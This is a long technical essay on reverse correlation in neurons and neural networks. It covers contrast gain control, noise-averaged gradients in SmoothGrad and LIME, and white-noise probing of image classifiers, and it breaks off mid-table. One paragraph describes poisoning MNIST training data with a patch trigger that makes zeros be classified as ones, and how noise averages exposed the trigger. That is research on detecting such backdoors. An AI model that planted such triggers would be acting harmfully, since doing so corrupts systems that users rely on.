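The fixed S-shaped curve in the earlier example also gives a factor of about two, so it matters how the researchers measured gain. They fitted a linear-nonlinear model with one filter for all contrasts and a separate function g for each contrast, and took the gain from the horizontal scaling of g. If the cell were fixed and had one filter, g would be the same curve at every contrast, and lower contrast would only cover less of it. The measured curves were steeper at low contrast, and the units were not near saturation. *Neural circuits underlying auditory contrast gain control and their perceptual implications* takes a similar approach, first fitting a receptive field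 for each contrast to look for changes in shape, then fitting one for both contrasts.

In another experiment, which required no model fitting, Rabinowitz and colleagues inserted the same test sound at random moments into a sequence that switched between high and low contrast every second. Of 63 units, 61 responded more strongly to the test sound at low contrast, with a median firing rate 2.6 times as high. In the 18 units whose responses gave reliable estimates of how fast the gain changed, the median time constant was 86 milliseconds after a switch to high contrast and 157 milliseconds after a switch to low contrast.

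So the neurons' sensitivity really does depend on recent sound. But this doesn't require any change in the parameters of the underlying circuit. A standard normalisation equation explains 99.9% of the variance in the average gain across eight contrasts:

G(σ) = a / (1 + bσⁿ)

The constants a, b and n stay the same while the contrast σ varies. With n = 1 and b = 0.352, the equation gives both median increases, 2.01 and 1.34. If a circuit measures σ over about the last tenth of a second, the whole system follows one fixed rule with a short memory. Contrast at frequencies away from a neuron's preferred one also affected its gain, which suggests that the surrounding network helps measure the contrast.

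Whether the cell "changes" then depends partly on what counts as its input. The cell has adapted if its input is the current chord and a few before it, but its function is fixed if the input includes everything the animal has heard in the last second. A fixed function with a much longer memory could in principle also describe the 42-second drift in visual cortex. The time course can rule out a fixed function of the recent input, but not a fixed rule that updates a slow internal state.

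### One fixed model for both stimuli in the retina

A more direct test is to fit one fixed model to responses under one stimulus and check what it predicts for another. Simmons, Prentice and colleagues (2013), in *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina*, ran this test on guinea pig ganglion cells. They alternated ten-minute blocks of white-noise checkerboards and correlated stimuli, and measured how strongly pairs of cells fired together.

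Their measure, excess correlation, is the average proportional increase in correlation over white noise, so a value of 1 means that the correlations doubled. They made the predictions with linear-nonlinear models fitted to white noise, adjusting only the threshold to match each cell's average firing rate.

| Stimulus | Correlated in | Measured excess correlation | Fixed model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
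| Natural movie | space and time | 0.51 ± 0.18 | too high |
| Short-range correlated noise | space and time | 0.14 ± 0.05 | too high |
| Short-range correlated noise | space only | 0.27 ± 0.09 | similar |
| Multiscale patterns | space only | 1.36 ± 0.26 | similar |

(The measured values include all recorded cells, while the comparison with the model uses only those with good receptive field estimates.)

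The fixed model reproduced the measured correlations when the stimulus was correlated only in space, but not when the stimulus correlations extended over time. Simmons and colleagues then used maximum likelihood to estimate new filters from the noise correlated in space and time. These filters were faster and tended to have stronger surrounds. Models with both the new filters and new gains reproduced the measured correlations.

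The result locates the problem better than simply comparing two filters, because a fixed filter could handle strong spatial correlations. But the result rules out only a fixed linear-nonlinear model. Retinal circuits contain nonlinear stages before the ganglion cell, and a fixed model that included them might account for the result.

Vystrčilová and colleagues ran a similar test on their 2026 marmoset recordings. They kept the spatial filter fitted to white noise or to natural movies and refitted the temporal filters and the output function on the other stimulus. In all four groups of cells, this hybrid model predicted responses less well than a model fitted entirely to the new stimulus. The two should predict equally well if the spatial filter is a fixed property of the cell. Using filters from movies lowered the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to noise by 0.08 to 0.20,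 and using filters from noise lowered the correlation for movies by 0.02 to 0.08.

The asymmetry could mean that movies, which contain little fine detail, constrain the filters less well. Vystrčilová and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because the filters estimated from white noise lack the surround that ganglion cells are known to have. They suggest that the cells do not engage the surround during white noise.

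A fixed cell could behave that way too. A surround covers many pixels, and in fine-grained white noise their fluctuations largely cancel, whereas in a movie neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together. If the surround has a threshold, its input will cross it more often during movies than during noise. The recordings can't show whether the cell changed, because the experiment presented all the noise before the movies instead of alternating them.

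Stronger surrounds may serve efficient coding. If so, they should remove correlations from the movies and flatten their spatial spectrum. Synthetic filters designed for this, with centres of realistic size, achieved 88% of the flattening needed for a completely flat spectrum. The filters estimated from movies changed in the direction that efficient coding predicts, but they achieved only 10% in ON parasol cells and almost none in the other three groups.

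### What frozen weights leave open

A sufficiently flexible fixed model can reproduce much of this behaviour. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* describes fitting deep neural networks to the responses of single neurons to speech. For most neurons, the networks explained more of the variance than a linear receptive field did. At any moment, such a network is equivalent to a linear field, whose gain and shape change as the speech goes on even though the network's weights stay fixed.

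A trained network's weights are fixed, but a unit's effective gain for one input can still depend on the other inputs. Many language models divide a layer's activations by their root mean square. Suppose a unit reads only the first of 100 activations, which has the value 2. If the other 99 have a root mean square of 1, the unit receives 1.97 after normalisation. If they have a root mean square of 3, it receives 0.67. This resembles the ferret experiment, in which the same sound evoked a weaker response in a high-contrast context.

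Normalisation can also change the estimated direction. Take a unit with equal weights on two inputs:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂) / √(x₁² + x₂²)

For radially symmetric noise, the average points along the weights, (1, 1), because an input and its mirror image have the same length and so are normalised equally. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian, and x₁ has three times the standard deviation of x₂, the whitened average points along (0.59, 1). Swapping the standard deviations changes the direction to (1, 0.59).

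The unit seems to have become less sensitive to whichever input varies more, as efficient coding predicts and as the cat cells appeared to do. Adding a ReLU to the unit's output doesn't change these directions. A physiologist recording from the unit could easily mistake this apparent change in sensitivity for adaptation, although the function is fixed and has no memory.

Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, normally uses averages stored during training once training is over, so it rescales each activation by a constant. If an experimenter leaves it in training mode, it uses the averages of the current batch instead. A unit's response to one image then depends on the other images shown with it, so changing the probe distribution would change the function the network computes.

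Context can also change a network's state without changing its weights. In a language model, a unit's activation at one word depends on the words before it, so the same word can evoke different activations. But an experimenter can remove the earlier words completely by starting a new sequence, and then present the same word after any chosen context. The model doesn't need minutes to readapt between stimulus sets, as a cat's visual cortex does.

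## What noise probes measure in a multi-layer network

If a network processes each image separately, experimenters don't need to remove the effects of earlier images. When we probe one of its units with Gaussian noise, how much the direction of the reverse-correlation average can change with the noise depends on how many filters the unit combines.

### From one filter to many

A unit in the first layer has one filter, w, so its gradient lies along w. The average for Gaussian white noise points along the mean gradient, E[∇f], so it also lies along w, regardless of the noise's width or centre.

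A unit in the second layer adds up the outputs of many first-layer units:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here aⱼ is its weight on first-layer unit j, which has filter wⱼ and bias bⱼ. At any given input, the gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the units that are active. The mean gradient is therefore

E[∇f] = Σⱼ aⱼ P(unit j is active) wⱼ

Training sets the weights aⱼ and the filters wⱼ. The probabilities also depend on the noise, which the experimenter chooses. (If the second-layer unit has a ReLU of its own, each probability becomes the chance that both units are active at once.)

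The same reasoning works at any depth. As long as the same units stay active, a ReLU network is a linear map plus a constant. Active units pass on their sums unchanged, so removing the inactive units and multiplying the remaining weights layer by layer gives the map. Each pattern of active units has its own map, and the mean gradient is the average of these maps, weighted by how often each pattern occurs under p.

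Paninski noted a similar dependence for neurons. When a cell has several filters, the expected spike-triggered average depends strongly on the input distribution, even if that distribution is radially symmetric.

No bias correction removes this dependence, because even a perfect estimate of E[∇f] is an average over p.

### A unit that turns with σ

Take a variant of the earlier function that adds two ReLUs:

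f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 2)

It divides the plane into four regions, each with a different gradient. The table shows the share of zero-centred Gaussian white noise that falls in each region.

| Active terms | Gradient | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 48.9% | 42.1% | 34.6% |
| First only | (1, 0) | 48.9% | 42.1% | 34.6% |
| Second only | (0, 2) | 1.1% | 7.9% | 15.4% |
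| Both | (1, 2) | 1.1% | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Mean gradient | | (0.5, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.32) | (0.5, 0.62) |
| Angle from the x₁ axis | | 5.2° | 32.4° | 51.0° |

At σ = 1, an experimenter would conclude that the unit responds to x₁ and barely to x₂. At σ = 4, x₂ would seem to matter more. Neither average is the gradient at any input, since every nonzero gradient points at 0°, 63.4° or 90°.

The average's direction depends on σ here because of the bias of −2. Without it, the second term would be active for half of the inputs at every σ, and the average would stay at 63.4°. In any ReLU network without biases, scaling an input up or down doesn't change which units are active, so the width of noise centred on zero has no effect on the average's direction. In a network with biases, the direction depends on the width relative to the biases. As σ grows, the example's bias becomes negligible and the average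 approaches 63.4°.

### Moving the centre

This unit's apparent feature also depends on the centre of the noise, as the squaring cell's did. With σ fixed at 1, the example's average, measured from the centre, points at 2.7° when the centre is (2, 0), 63.4° when it is (0, 2) and 88.7° when it is (−2, 2), a range of 86°.

Something similar happens in real cells. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, flashed natural images at mouse and axolotl retinas for 300 milliseconds each, adding a different dim checkerboard each time. For each image, they averaged the checkerboards, weighting each checkerboard by the number of spikes it evoked. In about 14% of the mouse cells and 17% of the axolotl cells, the average changed sign between images, so the same cell fired more in response to added light in one image and added darkness in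 another. All the images had the same mean luminance and contrast, and the researchers interleaved them to prevent adaptation to any one image.

A model with one filter and an increasing function g cannot produce these sign changes, because its gradient always points the same way. A squaring cell's gradient can change sign but not shape, so it cannot explain why some of the local averages also moved to a different part of the image. Goldin and colleagues therefore fitted a two-layer convolutional network to the responses to unperturbed images. The network's gradients predicted the local averages of the sign-changing cells much better than a one-filter model did, even though the network had never been trained on a checkerboard.

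The network's first layer had learned some filters that respond to light and others that respond to darkness, and the sign-changing cells drew on both. Researchers tested this directly in the mouse retina by using a drug to block the pathway that carries responses to light increases. Only 4% of the averages that had favoured light remained, while those that favoured darkness were largely unchanged. So a fixed combination of two pathways is enough to explain the change of sign.

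### Evolution strategies

Machine learning uses the same average for optimisation. Evolution strategies improve a network without computing any derivatives, by trying out random changes to its parameters and keeping more of the changes that score well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used them to train agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots. If θ is the list of parameters, F(θ) is the agent's score and ε is standard Gaussian noise, then

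∇ E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The right-hand side is a response-weighted average, with the score as the response and the parameter changes as the probes. The left-hand side is the gradient of a blurred version of F, whose value at each point is a Gaussian-weighted average of F around that point. The blurred function has a gradient even where F jumps, so the same interpretation applies to a unit that switches on abruptly.

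The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault drew the connection to neurons in *Reverse correlation*, a post on the blog xcorr. If we add the noise to the stimulus instead of the parameters, the formula gives the response-triggered average for Gaussian white noise. On this reading, an experimenter can use the average to see how to change a stimulus to get a bigger response.

Mineault also recommends a trick that Salimans and colleagues used, testing every perturbation ε along with its opposite, −ε. For a neuron, this means showing each noise image and its negative. Any part of the response that is the same for both cancels exactly, instead of only on average, which can reduce sampling noise.

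The direction's dependence on σ hardly matters for optimisation, because each step only has to improve the score and the next step uses a new average around the new parameters. The dependence becomes a problem when somebody treats a single direction as a description of what the system does.

### SmoothGrad and LIME

Two popular methods for explaining the output of a trained network do use the direction as a description. SmoothGrad starts from the gradient of a classifier's score with respect to the pixels of one image. Displayed as a picture, this gradient tends to look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient along a very short path between two images that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They therefore proposed averaging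 the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This is a direct estimate of the mean gradient around x.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a model's output without using gradients. It perturbs an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually linear, giving more weight to perturbations close to the original. The fitted coefficients are the explanation.

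Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME converge to the same answer. The simplified version draws Gaussian noise around the input and fits an ordinary linear regression, without distance weights or a penalty for using many features. With noise of covariance C, both methods give

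C⁻¹ cov(x, f(x))

which is the whitened average measured from the centre of the noise. The proof uses Stein's lemma for SmoothGrad and least squares for LIME, the same two routes that lead to the whitened average in reverse correlation.

In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number the simplified LIME needs grows slightly faster than linearly. SmoothGrad needs fewer samples because each gradient contains a separate number for every pixel, while each output that LIME uses is a single number. A physiologist can record only outputs and so needs the larger number of samples.

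Standard LIME for images differs more, because it switches whole patches of the image on and off. *What does LIME really see in images? (2021)* reports that for sufficiently regular functions, a patch's coefficient is approximately the sum of the partial derivatives with respect to its pixels. For complicated functions, the gradient at a single image may approximate this coefficient poorly.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the comparison to eight methods. All of them fit a linear model to the network near an input, but they differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise, LIME multiplies features by zero or one, and Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero. These choices affect the answer even when the network is linear. In that case, SmoothGrad recovers the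 weights, while the usual versions of LIME and Integrated Gradients recover each weight multiplied by the corresponding input value.

### Centre, size and shape

Mineault's main argument on xcorr is that reverse correlation, like LIME, requires someone to choose the centre, size and shape of a neighbourhood, and that different choices give different estimates. Physiologists usually centre the neighbourhood on uniform grey and spread it equally in all directions, but neither choice is a property of the cell. Mineault cites a 1978 experiment by Movshon and colleagues as an example of a deliberate choice. They studied complex cells, whose reverse-correlation average is close to zero around grey. They kept one line on the screen as an anchor and added a second, which let them map how such a cell weighted different positions.

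The size of the neighbourhood affects the maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye and preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, though they found that the best level depended on the image. *SAM (2020)* reported large differences between maps made at σ = 0.2 and those made at 0.1 and 0.3. The differences were smaller for networks trained to withstand adversarial changes to their inputs.

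Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain this by splitting the network's function into waves of different frequencies. Taking a gradient amplifies the parts of the function that change rapidly as a pixel's value changes. Averaging over noise suppresses these parts, and more noise suppresses more of them. Together, they let through a band of frequencies that depends on σ.

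A simple function is enough to reverse the ranking of two pixels. Take f(x) = sin(x₁) + ½ sin(4x₂), with the noise centred on zero. The mean gradient is

(exp(−σ²/2), 2 exp(−8σ²))

This is (1.00, 1.85) at σ = 0.1, so the second pixel looks nearly twice as important as the first. At σ = 0.5 it is (0.88, 0.27), and the first looks about three times as important as the second. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such contradictions can also occur in a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. One of their remedies is a rule for choosing σ based on how well the band matches the frequencies in the network's function. Sharing a rule makes explanations from different laboratories comparable, but each explanation still describes only one scale.

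The noise may also produce inputs unlike those the network was trained on. *AdaptGrad (2024)* points out that SmoothGrad's usual σ, 20% of the pixel range, generates impossible pixel values, and attributes much of the noise that remains in the maps to them. At that σ, half of the samples for a black pixel fall outside the valid range, compared with about 1% for a mid-grey pixel.

High-dimensional noise also produces almost no samples near its centre. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the full range of each value is 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 places nearly every sample at a distance of about 78 from the image. The average therefore describes what the network does in a shell around the image, which may differ from what it does at the image itself.

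Even in two dimensions, samples from the outer part of a neighbourhood can dominate a local fit. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted logistic models to a small neural network around 50 points near its decision boundary, using Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Only 4.3% of the samples fell within 0.3 of the centre, where the mean squared difference between the fitted model's probability and the network's was 0.109, about twice the average over the whole neighbourhood.

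In another experiment, Burger changed only how the samples were generated. The model was a random forest, an average of many decision trees, which predicted from six features in census records. For each of 250 records, Burger fitted a baseline explanation using similar real records and then compared explanations from other samples with it:

| Samples | Most important feature changed | Squared error on nearby real records |
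|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.0064 |
| New draw from the same records | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Same values, shuffled between records | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

The second row shows how often the top feature changed by chance. Shuffling keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features, and it changed the top feature more than twice as often as chance did. The shuffled explanations still predicted the forest's output almost as well, so an explanation that predicts well may rank the features incorrectly. LIME's own sampler changed the top feature most often and gave the worst fit. It differs from the baseline in several ways, including how widely it spreads the samples, so the experiment can't identify which difference is responsible.

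### Is a local summary legitimate?

Arguably, none of this is an error, because a linear summary of a nonlinear function has to describe some region, and two summaries of different regions can both be correct. Han and colleagues support this argument formally with what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If a function is not linear, any linear explanation that fits it well in one neighbourhood fits it badly in some other neighbourhood. They conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile, but that the best linear fit within a specified neighbourhood is well defined.

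In the two-ReLU example, the best linear fit at σ = 1 explains 69% of the response variance at that σ. At σ = 4, the same weights explain only 30%, while the best linear fit for σ = 4 explains 62%.

The reply works if the conclusion is limited to the region that was probed. Averaged over Gaussian noise with σ = 1 around zero, this unit's response rises 11 times as fast with x₁ as with x₂. That doesn't justify saying "the unit detects x₁", because the unit also responds strongly to x₂ once x₂ exceeds 2. The report should also include the share of variance explained, to show how well a linear summary fits within the region. Beyond a certain point, more samples don't raise that share. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations (2026)* found that with enough samples, sampling error almost disappeared, leaving only the error of approximating the model with five coefficients. Shrinking the neighbourhood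 generally improved the fit.

A stronger objection is that a method meant to explain one prediction can depend on the model's behaviour on other inputs. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) give the example of a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when a sixth feature is negative, and x₃ and x₄ when it is positive. For an input whose sixth feature is negative, changing x₃ has no effect. But Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features by averaging each one's contribution over all combinations of the others, generally give x₃ some credit, in proportion to the probability that the sixth feature is positive. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME has a similar problem.

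This is the same kind of average as the mean gradient of a ReLU network, which also mixes maps from different regions, weighted by each region's probability. It describes the neighbourhood reasonably well but is misleading about a single prediction. Amoukou and Brunel instead group inputs for which the features have similar importance and report the importance separately for each group. The regions then depend on the model's behaviour rather than on a preset σ.

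### One gradient per input

One can also report the gradient at every input instead of averaging it. Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) did this in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, using recordings from the auditory cortex of five people with epilepsy who listened to half an hour of stories. For each of 97 recording sites, they trained a convolutional ReLU network to predict neural activity from the preceding 400 milliseconds of sound. At each moment, the pattern of active units determined a linear map, which was the filter the network applied to that sound.

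The networks predicted responses better than a single linear filter did at 87 of the 97 sites. The filters changed in three main ways as the speech went on. Some grew or shrank without changing shape, some shifted in time but kept their shape, and some changed shape. They varied more in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly a higher auditory area, than in Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex. A site's average filter over all the sounds was close to its ordinary linear receptive field, though the resemblance was weaker at sites with more varied filters.

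These filters belong to the fitted network, and the data may not determine them well. To check, Keshishian and colleagues trained 20 networks per site, leaving out a different twentieth of the training data each time, and kept only the filter values that had the same sign in at least 19 networks. With an artificial network, one can compute the gradients of the original exactly, without fitting a second model.

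But each exact gradient holds only within its own linear region, which may be so small that an imperceptible change to the image crosses its border. SmoothGrad was meant to solve this problem. Listing exact gradients for thousands of inputs also produces thousands of filters that still need to be summarised.

A neuron's tuning can be summarized by a subspace instead of a single filter. *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits* defines such a subspace for each neuron using local linear approximations of networks fitted to ferret auditory cortex. One way to find a tuning subspace is to average the outer products of the gradients, E[∇f ∇fᵀ], because opposite gradients would cancel if averaged directly. The eigenvectors of this matrix with nonzero eigenvalues span every direction that affects the response somewhere in the sampled region.

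For the two-ReLU unit, they span the plane of x₁ and x₂ at every σ. In a network with a thousand inputs, this would correctly rule out the other 998. The order of importance within the plane still depends on the noise. The leading eigenvector lies at 3° from the x₁ axis when σ = 1 and at 70° when σ = 4.

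## Experiments that probe image classifiers with noise

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied reverse correlation to several trained image classifiers, using the label each network assigned as the response. They also averaged the noise that activated single units. In some experiments they changed the noise, which gives early but limited evidence of how much the averages depend on it.

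### One average for each class

The procedure adapts the classification image from psychology. Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of an image, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then gave it a million white-noise images of 28 by 28 pixels, grouped the images by the label the network assigned, and averaged each group. The average for "3" is a response-triggered average, where the response is 1 when the label is "3" and 0 otherwise.

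The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. To measure how much information the averages carried, Borji and Lin used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit by each average, pixel by pixel, summed the products, and chose the class with the highest total. Random guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, white-noise averages | 25.8% |
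| Convolutional network, averages of noise built from digit components | 35.5% |
| Logistic regression, white-noise averages | 47.6% |
| Mean image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 83.8% |

These scores measure how well a template separates the digits, not how accurately it describes the network. The mean digit images score far higher than the network's averages, even though they are computed without a network.

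Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so its weight vectors, one per class, are a good description of it. Its noise averages scored much lower than its weights, partly because its label depends on all ten weight vectors. The label changes only at the boundaries between classes, and the boundary between classes j and k is perpendicular to wₖ − wⱼ. For Gaussian white noise, the average for class k is therefore a weighted sum of these differences, with coefficients that depend on how often the noise falls near each boundary. Even with unlimited data, the average for "3" includes the weights of other digits.

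Borji and Lin suggest that the digit-like averages may mean convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. The evidence for this is weak. The logistic regression averages scored higher despite looking nothing like digits, and the averages from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, didn't resemble those classes either.

In a more convincing test, half of the zeros in the training set were given a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner and relabelled as ones. The trained network then misclassified test zeros that had the patch, and its white-noise averages showed strong activity where the patch had been, so white noise can clearly reveal a feature that a network has learned. The average gradient of the network's training error, measured on digits, showed the patch only faintly. But that gradient tends to be small wherever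 the network is already confident and correct, so the comparison doesn't show that noise is the better probe in general.

### Noise that resembles the training images

For their second kind of noise, Borji and Lin described each of the 60,000 training digits as a sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are patches of stripes that fade at the edges. They reduced the wavelet weights to 250 components, which accounted for 96.1% of the variance. To make a noise image, they chose a random value for each component, scaled to the range found in the digits, and added up the wavelets with the resulting weights.

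With a million of these images, the averages looked more like digits and the score rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding change lowered the score from 23.71% to 21.67%. With a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the drop is probably real for these averages. It might not appear with another trained network or another draw of noise.

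The rise on MNIST doesn't necessarily mean that averages from the new noise represent the network more accurately. Gabor noise is correlated, and Borji and Lin don't describe whitening the class averages. Without whitening, an average is biased towards the patterns that vary most in the noise, which here come from real digits. The average could therefore look more like a digit, and score higher, even if it contained no more information about the network.

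They also used two image generators, trained just long enough to produce faint digit shapes. About 100 generated images were enough for recognisable averages, compared with around 10,000 white-noise images. But if the probe images already contain digits, any accurate classifier will sort them by digit and the averages will approach the mean digits, so two networks with very different filters would give almost the same result. Psychologists have a stronger reason to accept this trade-off, because people can't sit through a million trials. In *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, Duwell and Greenberg (2026) say these experiments usually need 5,000 to 10,000 trials, and they tailor the noise to reduce that number.

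Borji and Lin also varied the amount of noise, using networks that distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 7. Each input was γ times a digit plus 1 − γ times a noise image. Over about 10 million trials, the template faded as the share of noise grew. The template from pure noise still resembled the one at γ = 0.3, but they give no measure of the similarity. Raising γ both moves the centre of the inputs towards real digits and shrinks the noise around them.

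### Classes that noise rarely reaches

The MNIST network labelled most of the white-noise images "8". Borji and Lin suggest that this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. The imbalance distorts the average for 8, because the class averages, weighted by how often each label occurs, add up to the mean of all the noise. If 90% of the images are labelled "8" and averages are measured from that mean, the average for 8 is −1/9 times the average of all the other images. The average for 8 is then a faint negative of the other digits rather than a template for 8. When Borji and Lin fed the ten class averages back into the network, it labelled the one for 8 as "2" and the other nine correctly, and this distortion may be why.

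Rare labels cause the opposite problem, because too few images go into their averages. In a run with a million Gabor-noise images, a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, classified 484,047 images as bags and only three as sandals, so the sandal average mostly reflects the noise in those three images. Two other kinds of network trained on MNIST never labelled a noise image "1".

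Coverage was much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin gave seven pretrained networks a million Gabor-noise images, built from components of CIFAR-10 photographs. ResNet101 assigned no images to 539 classes, and ResNet152 assigned none to 564. The other five networks left between 922 and 999 classes empty, and two of them put every image into a single class. Used as templates, ResNet152's average noise images for each class classified 90 of the 50,000 validation images correctly, when chance would give 50. The templates from each of the other five networks came within 13 images of chance.

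Borji and Lin expect more samples to help. However, if a network assigns none of a million noise images to a class, it probably assigns fewer than three in a million to that class in the long run. If so, collecting 1,000 images to average for that class would take more than 300 million noise images. The noise images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had trained on 224 by 224 images, so image size may explain some of the failure.

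Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a possible explanation for the empty classes. On eight datasets, they found that a network's predictions tend towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training set. In the later layers, unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well and produce smaller signals, so the output depends more on the fixed biases. Exceptions include images deliberately altered to fool a network.

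A network whose predictions are nearly constant can still assign almost all noise images to one class, because the label goes to the class with the highest score, however small its lead. Suppose ten class scores vary independently between noise images with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one class has a mean score 0.5 higher than the others. For typical scores, the softmax function gives that class a probability of only about 15%, yet it has the highest score for at least 99.8% of the images. Kang and colleagues did not test why a class such as "8" comes out ahead.

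Their result also matters for units inside the network. If noise produces weak signals in the later layers, averages over noise describe those layers in a state that photographs may rarely produce.

### Averages for single units

In the unit-level experiments, Borji and Lin fed networks a million random patterns and averaged them according to each unit's response. They report that the averages and the learned kernels (the filters of a convolutional layer) are "exactly the same". The supplement shows this match only for the first layer of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and gives no numerical measure of similarity. First-layer units have a single filter, so theory predicts the match for radially symmetric noise. The match confirms that the procedure works, but it doesn't show what happens in deeper layers.

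They also show averages from the second convolutional layer of the MNIST network and from deeper layers of the CIFAR-10 network, where a unit's input can cover the whole image. Many of these averages contain oriented edges. They can't be compared with a learned kernel, because a unit beyond the first layer has no single filter in pixel space.

Some filters in the CIFAR-10 network were dead with ReLUs, so Borji and Lin replaced the ReLUs in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that is never completely flat. A ReLU unit may be silent for all inputs, or only for noise. If its threshold is five standard deviations above the mean of its summed input, Gaussian noise activates it about once in 3.5 million images, so a million images will probably give no average, even though the unit might respond strongly to photographs. With tanh, every filter gets an average, but these averages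 describe a different network from the one with ReLUs.

Borji and Lin also averaged each layer's activations for each class, once over noise images and once over real images. The two averages were very similar in the final layer and less similar in earlier ones. As they explain, the final layer feeds directly into the class decision, so noise can be labeled "frog" only if it produces final-layer activations somewhat like those of real frogs. The similarity in that layer therefore largely results from sorting the images by label. The weaker similarity in earlier layers is more informative because it suggests that noise and photographs reach the same label through different patterns of activity. In a ReLU network, different patterns of active units usually mean different gradients, so the average for a deeper unit could well differ too, though Borji and Lin did not measure this.

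They also left spike-triggered covariance to future work, so their method can miss units that respond equally to a pattern and its negative, as complex cells do.

### Noise centred on a face

Adding the noise to an image near a class boundary can avoid empty classes. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) started with a face halfway between the average male and average female faces. They added 20,000 noise patterns made of striped waves at five scales, and had the network VGG-Face classify the results. It labelled 58.7% of them male and 41.3% female, so both classes had plenty of noise patterns to average. Sixteen people also judged 1,000 noisy faces each.

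The network's template, the difference between its two averages, had a correlation of 0.73 with the human template. The agreement came mainly from coarse patterns, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.76 at the two coarsest scales and at most 0.25 at the others. AlexNet, which was originally trained to classify objects rather than identify faces, produced a template that had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. Song and colleagues conclude that AlexNet uses completely different information than people do.

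Their check suggests another possibility. They applied each template to 26,902 photographs of faces and measured how far apart it put the male and female faces. VGG-Face's template separated them by 1.62 standard deviations. AlexNet's separated them by 0.35 in the wrong direction, barely more than the 0.30 for a scrambled template. Yet AlexNet, after training on the task, classified 89.3% of test faces correctly, so its template misses most of what lets it classify real faces. AlexNet may respond to noise around this one face differently from how it responds to ordinary photographs, or its response may be too nonlinear for one average to capture. The experiment used only one kind of noise and one central face, so it can't distinguish these explanations from a real difference in the networks' strategies.

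A network's performance also depends on the kind of noise. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that standard classifiers are unusually vulnerable to white noise and less affected by spatially correlated noise, unlike people. Training on noisy images made the networks behave more like people.

### The missing experiment

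None of these studies follows the same units through a controlled series of probe distributions. The closest unit-level comparison appears to be in *Manifolds and Modules* (2025), which examines a network trained to predict activity in mouse visual cortex. The distributions of orientation and direction selectivity across its units were similar whether the probes were moving patterns or pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. Individual units could still have changed substantially. For example, if half the units went from a selectivity of 0.2 to 0.8 and the other half did the reverse, the distribution would stay the same. A selectivity index also doesn't show whether a unit's preferred pattern has changed.

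In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, human observers looked for a Gabor patch in four types of noise, which varied pixels, lines, orientations or spatial frequencies. The types appeared in random order so that observers couldn't prepare for a particular one. The researchers estimated a separate filter from each type. *Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization* (2025) tested five ways of correcting human templates for natural statistics. Logistic regression and maximally informative dimensions were among the methods that worked best, but even these gave misleading results in some plausible situations.

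For a network, one would freeze a trained classifier, including the stored averages in its batch normalisation, and choose units at random from every layer. Each unit would then receive the same series of probes:

| Probe distribution | Compare with | Property that changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gaussian white noise around the mean training image | – | – |
| 2. The same noise at half and twice the σ | 1 | size |
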